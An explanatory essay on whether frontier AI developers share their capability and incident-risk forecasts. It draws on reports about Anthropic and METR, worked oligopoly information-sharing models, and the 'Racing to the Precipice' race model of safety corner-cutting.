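# Do AI developers share their forecasts of capability and incident risk, and do they share too little?

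## What developers forecast, and what sharing a forecast means

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A large training run takes a lot of time and money, so the developer needs some idea beforehand of what the finished model will be able to do and what might go wrong with it. Developers keep much of this forecasting private. Because they have different information, they could probably forecast better together, and governments and the public could prepare better if they knew the forecasts. But a developer that shares its forecasts may fall behind its competitors.

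### Two kinds of forecast

A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic estimate of what future models will be able to do. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave odds of better than 60% that AI could do research and development entirely on its own by the end of 2028, as the newsletter X-Risk Daily reported in *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Other forecasts appear in plans. The same month, Anthropic explained why it had postponed a security project and mentioned in passing that isolated networks looked infeasible within "the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed".

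An incident-risk forecast estimates how likely a given kind of serious harm or loss of control is over a stated period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of a catastrophe involving AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Developers' statements can be much looser, without a probability or a time period. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions "very low but not negligible". In August the company raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk (roughly, the risk from models that act against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that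 the August estimate covers only existing models and wished for a projection of the risk from future ones.

An incident report describes a harmful or unauthorised event that has already happened, and an evaluation result records how an existing model scored on a test. Neither is a forecast, but both are evidence that people can use to make one. Technical secrets, such as training methods or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), differ from all of these because a rival can build with them.

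In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models, should share with their counterparts abroad. She sorts information by whether it is proprietary and whether a leak could advance capabilities or endanger security. She judges weights, algorithmic secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies and pre-release test results too sensitive to share by default. She treats "AI risk estimates and capability forecasts" as less sensitive, a grey area to be decided case by case.

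### An early example: GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company made one internal forecast. It first trained much smaller models by the same methods, using up to 10,000 times less compute (the amount of calculation used in training). It measured each model's loss, a score of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and fitted a curve, *L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*, where *C* is compute and *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss, without looking at partial results, and the prediction was very close.

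Loss means little to people outside the field, so OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the Python problems in a test called HumanEval. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and registered its predictions before training ended. GPT-4's results were close to the predictions except on the easiest group, where it did worse than predicted.

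This success came in a relatively easy case. Many benchmark scores change less smoothly with scale, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong options. Accurate loss predictions are therefore weak evidence that a developer can predict capabilities, and even weaker evidence that it can predict accidents.

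The public learned of the forecast in March 2023, after the outcome was known. OpenAI plotted its curves on a scale that set GPT-4's compute at 1 and withheld the actual amount. Readers could see that the method worked but could not repeat it. The company said it hoped registering predictions before large training runs would become "a common goal in the field".

### What developers know that outsiders do not

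Developers' plans are another source of private knowledge, alongside small-scale experiments of this kind. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company can state before training starts: when training will begin and end, how much compute it will use, what data will go in, and what level of capability the company expects. Belfield argues that disclosure would add little work, since companies already have this information. A government could also check the items against one another. Compute, training time and data should roughly match the expected capability, and a mismatch would be a reason to ask questions.

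For 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, staff of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked inside Anthropic with access to scores for unreleased models, analyses of the pace of research, and the company's forecasts of how future models would perform. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and benchmark scores had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only the released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. Several well-informed outsiders had expected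 much less acceleration, which is decent evidence that the private information was worth having.

Internal measures of productivity are less reliable. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But that figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and it is hard to reconcile with a pace of progress that had only doubled.

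Finally, developers' logs can contain near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Developers can't share the ones they haven't yet found. In one of the 2026 incidents, an event from April went unnoticed in Anthropic's evaluation records for about three months, as the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, observed in a letter to the company.

### Reasons for keeping a forecast private

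The first concern about sharing forecasts is competitive advantage. Belfield notes that expected dates, compute and capability would give rivals insight into a company's costs and performance, and that rivals might change their own release plans in response. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence "could accelerate other AI developers".

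Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and might also give others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. The roadmap argument appeals to an information hazard, meaning harm that can follow from spreading true information. The argument may well be sincere, but commercial and safety motives would lead to the same cuts, so an outsider cannot tell how much each one mattered. In 2023, OpenAI also cited both competition and safety for withholding GPT-4's size and compute. Thurnherr gives a clearer example of an information hazard. A forecast that a coming model will be good at a particular misuse could give a criminal a reason to try to get access to it.

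Anthropic may also have been thinking of investors. It was preparing to list on the stock market while METR was working, and a company that sells shares has to be careful about promising or disowning future products. McCandlish did not give the listing as a reason, so this is a guess.

Legal liability is another reason not to share forecasts. Belfield mentions the allegation that openness about training data could give evidence to copyright plaintiffs. Similarly, a written estimate that a model might cause a certain harm could help a plaintiff argue that the developer foresaw it. Competition law is also a constraint. Regulators sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive, and exchanging them privately with a few chosen rivals can look like collusion.

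### Who would receive it

How much these reasons weigh depends on the audience.

Sharing a forecast with rivals carries the most commercial risk because they can make the most direct use of it, and competition law applies fully. Some developers already exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing with governments is commercially safer, provided that they do not leak. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies promised to give trusted actors, such as home governments, details that they could not publish. The EU now has its own forecasting duty. Thurnherr warns that companies may stop volunteering information to a government institute that passes it around too freely.

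An aggregator could collect forecasts in confidence and publish only the pooled figure. Belfield suggests a third party like this to ease competition concerns, though his suggestion is about security information. How well pooling hides each forecast depends on how many developers contribute. If two developers contribute to a simple average, each can work out the other's forecast by doubling the average and subtracting its own. With five contributors, each learns only the mean of the other four.

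The public is the widest audience, and it includes everyone above as well as investors, litigants and criminals. It may also get a different version of a forecast. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out that uncertainty. METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

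A developer can share a forecast's conclusion while withholding both the uncertainty and the evidence. Anyone combining several forecasts needs at least the uncertainty, to give better forecasts more weight.

### What pooling could gain

Some unknowns matter to every developer, such as the date when models will first manage a certain kind of work unaided. Economists would call this common uncertainty, because the answer affects all firms alike. Each developer holds a private signal about that date, meaning noisy information that only it observes. Pooling signals reduces common uncertainty much more than firm-specific uncertainty, such as whether one company's new data centre will open on time.

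Variance measures how uncertain an estimate is, and its reciprocal, precision, has a convenient property: the precisions of independent pieces of information add up. Let *v* be the variance of what everyone believes before seeing any private signal, and *m* the variance of the error in each signal. The starting belief contributes a precision of 1/*v* and *n* independent signals contribute *n*/*m*, so the variance that remains after pooling is

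1 / (1/*v* + *n*/*m*).

This assumes bell-shaped errors and honest reports. If errors are correlated, part of each one is common to all the developers, and averaging cannot remove that part. With a correlation of *r* between any two errors, the average of the signals has an error variance of *rm* + (1 − *r*)*m*/*n*, which takes the place of *m*/*n*. Setting *v* and *m* both to 1 gives these values:

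| Developers pooling | Variance left, independent errors | Variance left, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.355 |

If the unit is a year, a developer on its own has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about eight and a half months. Pooling five developers' forecasts reduces it to about five months if their errors are independent, but only to a little over seven if their errors are correlated. With correlated errors, adding more developers never brings the variance below 0.33, the level that two developers with independent errors reach.

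Developers' forecast errors are probably correlated because developers read the same benchmarks. If a benchmark overstates what AI systems can do, everyone who extrapolates from it errs in the same direction. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this has happened. Several influential forecasts rely on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and tests that a computer can grade favour tidy tasks over messy real work. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in practice. If he is right, the internal records that developers keep private are also the least correlated part of what they know, and would add the most to a pooled forecast.

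Shared biases have a similar effect. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and AI experts had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. Averaging only the leaders' forecasts would preserve their optimism, but adding outsiders' forecasts might cancel some of it.

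### What "too little" would mean

Developers under-provide forecasts when they share less than would be best for society, because they bear the drawbacks of sharing while others get much of the benefit. To show this, one would need more than evidence of secrecy. One would have to show that the total benefit of sharing outweighs the total drawbacks, and that a developer's own share of the benefit is too small to make it share voluntarily.

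Suppose that by publishing a forecast, a developer would lose 10 in competitive advantage and gain 2 in goodwill, while everyone else would gain 15. Forecasts are under-provided in this case, because the developer keeps quiet even though the total benefit of 17 exceeds its loss of 10. If others would gain only 5, the total benefit is 7 and keeping quiet is the right outcome. Society loses less than 10 if some of the developer's loss is business that moves to a rival, because the rival's gain offsets it. If the forecast is an information hazard, society can lose more than the developer does, because much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the disclosure.

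Nobody has estimated these numbers for AI forecasts. Belfield finds "substantial societal benefits" in publishing expected capability and says they must be weighed against commercial cost, but he quantifies neither. A drop in variance from 0.50 to 0.375 is also useful only if somebody acts on the information, for example if a safety institute books its testers earlier or a cyber agency prepares its defences in time. Developers do have some private incentive to share. Anthropic invited METR in, and thezvi credits the company with voluntarily disclosing a good deal in August.

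## Market models of competitors who could pool their forecasts

Since the early 1980s, economists have used models much simpler than AI development to study what firms lose by sharing forecasts and what everyone else gains. In these models, a few firms sell similar products, and each has its own noisy estimate of demand or its costs. In one version, pooling the estimates makes society better off but every firm worse off, so the firms share too little. In other versions, firms share willingly, and they may do so even when society would be better off if they didn't.

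### How the models work

Most of these models follow the same sequence. The firms first make a binding decision about whether to share what they will learn. Chance then determines the unknown, which may be the strength of demand for all the firms' products or each firm's costs. Each firm sees a private signal about the unknown and shares it if it has agreed to. Finally the firms compete, and each does the best it can given what it knows and what it expects the others to do. In quantity (Cournot) competition, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. In price (Bertrand) competition, firms set prices and customers decide how much to buy from each.

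The order matters because a firm that agrees to share before it has seen any information reveals nothing by agreeing. For AI developers, the closest equivalent is a standing agreement to exchange forecasts about models they have not yet planned. If a developer instead decides whether to release a forecast it has already made, rivals can draw conclusions from its choice.

The models also differ in whether a firm must share its own signal to receive the others'. Currarini and Feri distinguish unilateral disclosure from quid pro quo contracts in their handbook survey, *Information sharing in oligopoly*. Under unilateral disclosure, each firm chooses whether to reveal its signal and sees whatever the others reveal, even if it withholds its own. Under a quid pro quo contract, only firms that reveal their signals see those of the others.

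### A worked example with two firms

Suppose two firms make the same product at the same constant cost per unit. After subtracting that cost, the price is

price = *a* + θ − *q*₁ − *q*₂,

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the firms' outputs, *a* is a known number and θ is the unknown part of demand, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each firm sees a signal, *s*₁ or *s*₂, equal to θ plus an independent error that also has a variance of 1. All the distributions are bell-shaped.

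To find its best output, a firm adds its estimate of θ to *a*, subtracts the output it expects from its rival and halves the result. Its expected profit is then the square of its output. Each firm produces *a*/3 on average, so its profit averages *a*²/9 plus the variance of its output. Forecasts affect only the variance. A firm profits from information by producing more when demand is strong and less when it is weak. Kirby (1988) proves in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms* that sharing raises profits exactly when it makes each firm's output vary more.

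If neither firm shares, a firm that sees the signal *s* estimates both θ and its rival's signal at *s*/2. Each firm produces *a*/3 + *ks*, where *k* is the weight it gives its signal. Profit is highest when *k* = ½(½ − *k*/2), which gives *k* = 1/5. A signal has a variance of 2, so the forecast-dependent part of each firm's expected profit is 2*k*² = 2/25, or 0.080.

If both firms share their signals, both estimate θ as (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/3, and each produces *a*/3 plus a third of that estimate. The sum of the two signals has a variance of 6, so each firm earns 6/81, or 0.074.

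If only firm 1 reveals its signal, firm 2 knows both signals and can work out exactly what firm 1 will produce. When firm 1 produces *a*/3 + *ks*₁, firm 2's best output is *a*/3 + ½(⅓ − *k*)*s*₁ + *s*₂/6. Firm 1 anticipates this, so its best output has *k* = 1/6. Firm 1 earns 2/36, or 0.056. Firm 2 produces *a*/3 + *s*₁/12 + *s*₂/6 and earns 14/144, or 0.097.

| A firm's forecast-dependent profit | Rival keeps quiet | Rival reveals |
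|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps quiet | 0.080 | 0.097 |
| Firm reveals | 0.056 | 0.074 |

Each firm earns more by withholding its signal, whatever its rival does. Both firms also earn more when neither reveals its signal than when both do, so they would reject a binding contract to pool their signals.

Customers would want the firms to sign a sharing agreement because it would raise consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value the product above what they pay. Consumer surplus here is half the square of total output, and its forecast-dependent part rises from 0.120 to 0.148 when both firms share. The firms' combined profit falls from 0.160 to 0.148, but total surplus, the sum of the two, still rises from 0.280 to 0.296. *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition* (Liu and Rahimian, 2026) derives surplus formulas for the same demand curve, and they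 give the same totals.

So pooling helps society and hurts each firm, but both effects can be small. If *a* is 10, the gain to society is less than 0.05% of the part of total surplus that does not depend on forecasts, which is about 44. If *a* is 2, so that the uncertainty is half as large as the known part of demand, the gain is nearly 1% of that part. Forecasts are worth pooling when demand is very uncertain, as it probably is for AI systems that do not yet exist.

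The firms lose when both become better informed because they then expand together and push the price down just when demand is strong. Without pooling, when one firm expands on an encouraging signal, its rival may have seen a less encouraging one and tends to expand by less. Kirby splits the effect of pooling into three parts. A firm gains because its own estimate becomes more accurate, loses because its rivals' estimates become equally accurate, and loses again because the differences between firms' signals disappear. In the example, a firm gains 0.017 from hearing its rival's signal and loses 0.023 from revealing its own in return.

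### Why the answer changes from market to market

The earliest such model, in Novshek and Sonnenschein's *Fulfilled Expectations Cournot Duopoly with Information Acquisition and Release* (1982), implied that firms were indifferent to complete sharing. Clarke's *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing* (1983) attributes this result to a simplifying assumption that each firm takes its rival to have seen the same signal, which is right only if the signals contain no error. Clarke calculated the expectations exactly and found that pooling never made all firms better off when they competed in quantities. Gal-Or's *Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1985) let firms choose how much to reveal and found that revealing nothing was the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no firm would want to change its choice on its own.

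Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, showed that the result reverses when firms compete in prices. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, found for two firms that it reverses again when firms are uncertain about their own costs instead of common demand. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, and Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, found the same for costs in larger groups of firms competing in quantities. Raith (1996) built a general model that includes nearly all the earlier ones as special cases. The table gives the results for substitute products, which rival AI models mostly are.

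| What is uncertain | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand common to all firms | Keep private: Clarke, Vives, Gal-Or (1985), Li, Raith. Indifferent: Novshek and Sonnenschein | Share: Vives, Raith |
| Each firm's own costs | Share: Gal-Or (1986), Li, Shapiro, Raith | Keep private: Gal-Or (1986) |

Disclosure changes what rivals do, and whether that helps the disclosing firm depends on when they do it. If firms face common demand and compete in quantities, a firm that tells its rivals demand will be strong leads them to produce more, which lowers the price when the firm most wants to sell. If they compete in prices, rivals who hear the same news raise their prices, so the firm can raise its own without losing as many customers.

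When costs are private, the information a firm could share is about itself. If firms compete on quantity, a firm with low costs wants its rivals to know, because they will expect it to produce a lot and will cut their own output. Rivals who learn that its costs are high will expand, but this does the firm less harm because it is selling little. On average, the firm gains from sharing its costs. If firms compete on price, rivals who learn that a firm has low costs expect it to charge low prices and lower their own, which takes sales from the firm when its profit on each sale is largest. Rivals who learn that its costs are high raise their prices, but the firm makes too little on each sale to benefit much, so on average it loses from sharing.

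Currarini and Feri present Raith's model as reducing most of these results to two effects. A firm gains from helping rivals understand their own market under price competition, and loses from it under quantity competition. It always gains from helping rivals understand its own situation. The second effect does not cover the bottom-right cell of the table. Under price competition, a rival's higher price sends customers to the firm, and those customers are worth less to it if its costs are high. The profit function in Raith's model has no term for this interaction between a firm's cost and its rival's price.

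The effects on society also differ between the cases in the table. Vives found that when firms face common demand and compete on quantity, they always share less than would be best for society. When they compete on price instead, they share, which may be best for society if their products are close substitutes. If the products are more distinct, firms may share even though society would be better off if they did not. Shapiro found that exchanging cost data under quantity competition raises profits and total welfare but leaves consumers worse off, because output varies less and consumers benefit from variation. Secrecy among competitors is therefore weak evidence that they share too little, unless we know what kind of market they are in.

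### Sharing as a step towards collusion

Clarke's explanation for firms that do pool demand forecasts is that pooling helps them collude. Firms that want to restrict output together must first agree on the state of the market, and they will find it hard to divide up production if some expect demand to fall by 5% while others expect it to rise by 20%. Pooling removes this disagreement. It also makes cheating easier to detect, because a firm that sells too much can no longer blame an unusual forecast.

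In the worked example, two firms that pool their signals, act as a single monopolist and split the proceeds equally each get a forecast-dependent profit of 0.083, slightly more than the 0.080 they get by keeping their signals private. The part of each firm's profit that does not depend on forecasts also rises, from *a*²/9 to *a*²/8, and in a large market this gain is far larger. The forecast-dependent part of total surplus falls to 0.250. Clarke gets the same ranking for his model in general: society does best when firms share and still compete, next best when they keep their information private, and worst when they share and collude.

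Clarke found that one firm could pay another for its information only in a market of two firms, and only if one has almost perfect information and the other's is reasonably good. With three or more firms, pooling among all of them never raises their combined profit.

He concluded that a trade association that pools its members' information is itself evidence of illegal cooperation. Competition authorities can then either encourage exchange while policing collusion more closely, or ban exchange as the safer second-best option. The argument is strong for the kind of market he modeled, but it assumes constant costs and identical products. Kirby showed what happens when costs are not constant.

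### Exclusive, reciprocal sharing

Kirby assumed that each extra unit costs more to make than the one before, and that only firms that contribute their signals receive the pooled result. Rising costs make it more expensive to misjudge output, so a better forecast is worth more. If each firm in the worked example has an added cost of *dq*², her condition for pooling to raise profits holds once *d* exceeds about 0.37. With *d* equal to 1, each firm's forecast-dependent profit rises from 0.049 to 0.053 when both share, and consumers gain too.

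Distinct products have a similar effect, because a firm loses less when its rival expands. In Currarini and Feri's account of Raith's model, pooling is profitable for two firms if an extra unit of a rival's output lowers a firm's price by less than 2/3 as much as an extra unit of its own. For five firms, the threshold is 1/3.

Reciprocity makes such an agreement hold. In Vives's model, two firms with distinct products could also gain from pooling, but each would withhold its own signal because it would receive the pooled result anyway. Kirby's rule excludes a firm that withholds. She proves that whenever sharing makes all the firms better off, none of them wants to leave. She concludes, contrary to Clarke, that pooling need not be a sign of collusion.

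The threat of losing access to pooled forecasts can keep firms in a pool even when they would all earn more without it. Liu and Rahimian return to constant costs and identical products and ask when a firm would leave a pool that everyone else has joined. With two firms, it always would. As the number of firms grows, leaving means giving up more information. When signals are as precise as in the worked example, five is the smallest number of firms at which none would leave. Each firm then has a forecast-dependent profit of 0.0231 inside the pool and 0.0230 if it leaves alone, but each would have 0.0313 if the pool had never existed. Total surplus is higher with the pool, at 0.405 against 0.391. If the error variance of the signals is more than about 1.6 times the variance of demand, a firm would leave however many others were in the pool.

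Such a pool may never start. A firm that contributes to an empty pool gets back only its own signal, so, as Kirby notes, it is also an equilibrium for no firm to share. Government agencies often collect industry statistics, and she suggests this may be a way to force some sharing for consumers' benefit when producers will not do it. Exclusive pools were also fairly rare in practice. Of 64 trade associations she surveyed, 24 ran an information exchange, and only eight of those restricted the results to participants.

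Some firms may prefer to share forecasts with only a few competitors. When the errors in firms' signals are correlated, two firms that exchange signals learn something about what the other firms have seen, and so about what they will do, while the other firms learn nothing in return. Currarini and Feri show that this can make an agreement between two firms worthwhile even if the products are identical. The advantage grows with the number of firms left out. AI developers' forecast errors are probably correlated, so a private exchange between two developers may be easier to arrange than a pool of all of them, and less useful to the rest.

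### Getting firms to tell the truth

All the results so far assume that a firm sharing its signal reports it honestly, but firms can gain by misreporting. Suppose both firms in the worked example have agreed to share and each believes the other. If firm 1 understates its signal by 1, firm 2 lowers its estimate of demand and cuts its output by 1/9, leaving more of the market to firm 1. Firm 1 gains from this whatever its signal is, so it always wants to understate. Firm 2 can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the report. Under price competition, firms are instead tempted to overstate demand so that rivals raise their prices.

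Kirby still offers some reasons to assume that firms report honestly. Firms may be able to check each other's reports at some cost, and a single firm may find it hard to distort an industry total. The first reason applies better to sales figures than to forecasts of AI capability, which nobody can check until the model exists. But an auditor with access to internal test results could check part of the evidence behind a forecast, as METR did at Anthropic.

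If reports can be verified immediately, every firm may end up disclosing. Currarini and Feri describe models in which each firm decides whether to disclose its costs after learning them. The firm with the lowest costs reveals them so that rivals will compete less aggressively. Rivals then infer that any silent firm has higher costs, so the firm with the next-lowest costs discloses to avoid being mistaken for a firm with higher costs, and so on until all have disclosed. This process can fail when rivals are unsure whether a silent firm knows its own costs. Likewise, an AI developer that publishes no forecast may simply not have made one.

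Firms may be unable to communicate anything when nobody can check their reports. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, identify conditions under which this happens between two firms with private costs. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, ask whether a mediator with no information of its own could help when firms compete in prices. The mediator commits to a procedure, collects a confidential report from each firm and sends each a private price recommendation. A firm can lie in its report and ignore the recommendation.

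If the private information concerns costs, the mediator cannot design recommendations that make firms both report honestly and follow the advice. A high-cost firm wants to charge a high price but gains relatively little when its rivals charge more, and these preferences conflict. If the information concerns each firm's own demand, the mediator can succeed only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average.

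The successful procedure uses information to reward honest reports. When every firm reports demand below a certain cutoff, the mediator sometimes tells them so. A firm that reports low demand therefore has a chance to learn about its rivals, but its rivals will charge lower prices on average. A firm that reports high demand benefits from its rivals' higher prices but learns nothing extra. Only a firm whose demand really is low finds the information worth the lower prices. Averaging normally distributed reports would not achieve this, because a firm would learn the same amount whatever it reported.

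No firm is worse off with such a mediator than without any communication. But where sharing could raise the firms' combined profit, even the best mediator achieves less than would be possible if honesty were guaranteed. The analysis also assumes that each firm's information is independent of the others' and matters directly only to that firm. This is an important restriction for AI forecasts because it excludes common uncertainty, where pooling would gain the most.

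AI developers may also be less tempted to understate their forecasts than the firms in the example are. The company leaders' forecasts that Todd scored were slightly optimistic. If the leaders skewed them deliberately, they were probably thinking more of investors or recruits than of a rival's output.

### An aggregator that adds noise

Liu and Rahimian's main proposal deals with common demand. A platform collects the firms' signals, adds random noise to each, and combines them into a single estimate that only participating firms receive. The noise protects each firm by limiting what rivals learn from its signal. Many statistical agencies and technology companies use the same idea, called differential privacy, to protect individuals in a dataset.

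With two firms, adding noise is not enough to get them to join, because it makes contributing less costly but also makes the pooled estimate less useful. The platform can solve this by adding information from a source other than the firms. A firm that stays out then misses this outside signal while its rival receives it. In the worked example, Liu and Rahimian's condition is met once the outside signal is about a fifth as precise as each firm's own, and both firms then join without any added noise. Each firm's forecast-dependent profit falls from 0.080 before the platform existed to about 0.076, but total surplus rises from 0.280 to about 0.305.

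If the outside signal is weaker than that, the platform can still get the firms to join by adding enough noise. With a lot of noise, a firm gives away very little and receives the outside signal in return, but it also contributes very little to the other firms' estimates. The platform should therefore add no more noise than it needs to make every firm join. Liu and Rahimian find cases in which even this minimum makes the pooled estimate so poor that society would have been better off without the scheme.

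For AI, the platform might be a safety institute or testing organisation that runs its own evaluations and shows the combined results only to developers that contribute forecasts. This would be more promising than an aggregator with no information of its own. But to keep developers interested, the institute would have to withhold its own findings from those that stayed out, and presumably from the public too. The mechanism also assumes that firms report honestly and that their errors are independent.

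### How well the models fit AI developers

Building computing capacity resembles quantity competition. A developer has to order chips and power well before it knows how much customers will want, and the more capacity the industry has, the less each developer can charge for using it. A forecast that models will soon be able to do far more paid work implies higher demand for every developer. This case falls in the top-left cell of the table, where firms keep their forecasts private even though sharing them would benefit society.

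Selling access to a finished model looks more like price competition. Developers post prices and customers compare them, so according to the top-right cell the same forecast should be worth sharing. The two predictions conflict, and the same companies compete in both ways. Kirby mentions a result that may help to decide between them. Under full information, firms that first choose their capacity and then set prices reach the same outcome as under quantity competition. The quantity model is probably the better guide to the large decisions if computing capacity stays scarce, but price competition matters more if developers have capacity to spare.

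Other features of the industry favour sharing. The cost of capacity probably rises steeply when everyone is trying to buy the same chips and electricity, which is Kirby's case for a reciprocal pool. Developers' models also differ somewhat in what they do well, but these differences would have to be large to make pooling worthwhile. With constant costs, five firms gain from pooling only if a rival's output affects a firm's price less than a third as much as the firm's own output does.

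Developers' incentive to share a forecast also depends on what it is about. A prediction that the whole field will reach some capability by 2028 concerns common demand. A prediction that one developer's next model will be unusually cheap to run is closer to news about its own costs, and a developer competing on capacity might want rivals to hear it. Under these models, we would then expect developers to announce their own strengths and keep quiet about the general trend. The public would get many forecasts, but not the ones that are most useful to pool.

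The largest gap in these models is harm to people outside the market, because total surplus counts only the firms and their customers. If using AI causes a fixed amount of harm per unit of output, sharing forecasts doesn't change the average harm in the worked example, because average output stays the same. If the harm is instead *h* times the square of total output, sharing increases the average harm because output varies more. Sharing then lowers total surplus minus harm when *h* is greater than about 0.29.

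This calculation leaves out the main benefit people hope to get from AI forecasts. In these models, a forecast is useful only to firms deciding how much to produce or what to charge. The models include no government that could prepare its defences, no public that could object, and no safety measures that a firm could take if it learned of a danger. An incident-risk forecast matters in them only as news that an accident might reduce demand or raise costs.

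## Race models: what developers do once they know where rivals stand

The market models leave out accidents and assume that every firm can keep selling no matter what its rivals achieve. Race models include accidents, and the developer that finishes first takes most of the prize. Developers can go faster by doing less safety work, so what they know about each other affects how much risk they take, both for their customers and for everyone else.

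An essay in Lawfare disputes that AI development is a race in this sense, arguing that it has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy the leader's advances, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its market. Modelers can account for this objection by assuming that losing does a developer less harm, and that assumption affects whether disclosure is dangerous.

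### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

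Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and finds losing as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners, because the gaps between teams are usually too big to close by dropping precautions when µ is large.

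Armstrong and colleagues work out what the teams do when no team knows any team's capability (even its own), when each team knows only its own, and when all teams know every team's. Their formulas are easiest to follow with two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

If the teams know nothing, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases that it was going to win anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team cuts its safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

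If each team knows its own capability, it chooses *s* = *x*/2. To see why, suppose the rival follows this rule. The rival's score, half its capability, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a team scoring *x* − *s* wins with probability *x* − *s*. Its expected payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest at *s* = *x*/2. Weak teams therefore take large risks. The more capable team always wins, and on average it has a 33% chance of causing a disaster.

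If both teams' capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. The weaker team gets nothing by losing, so it would drop all its precautions if that let it win. To stay ahead of a rival with no precautions, the stronger team must set its safety no higher than the gap. It can choose complete safety only if the gap is at least 1. The average chance of disaster rises to 42%.

Disclosure can raise or lower the risk. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the risk is 10%. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the risk is 80%. But if the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, disclosure reduces the risk from 40% to zero.

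The danger is higher on average when capabilities are public, because close races are more common than races in which every team is weak. When capabilities are private, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means all the other teams must be weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks if the top two teams are close. As µ grows, the chance that all *n* teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ, but the chance that the top two are close falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

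The formulas give these chances of disaster for a few other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (µ) | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, disclosure makes the race safer. The weaker team now benefits if its rival succeeds safely, so it has less reason to take risks, and the leader doesn't have to cut safety as much to stay ahead. If the *Lawfare* essay is right that losing an AI race does a developer little harm, this row may describe the industry better than the one above it.

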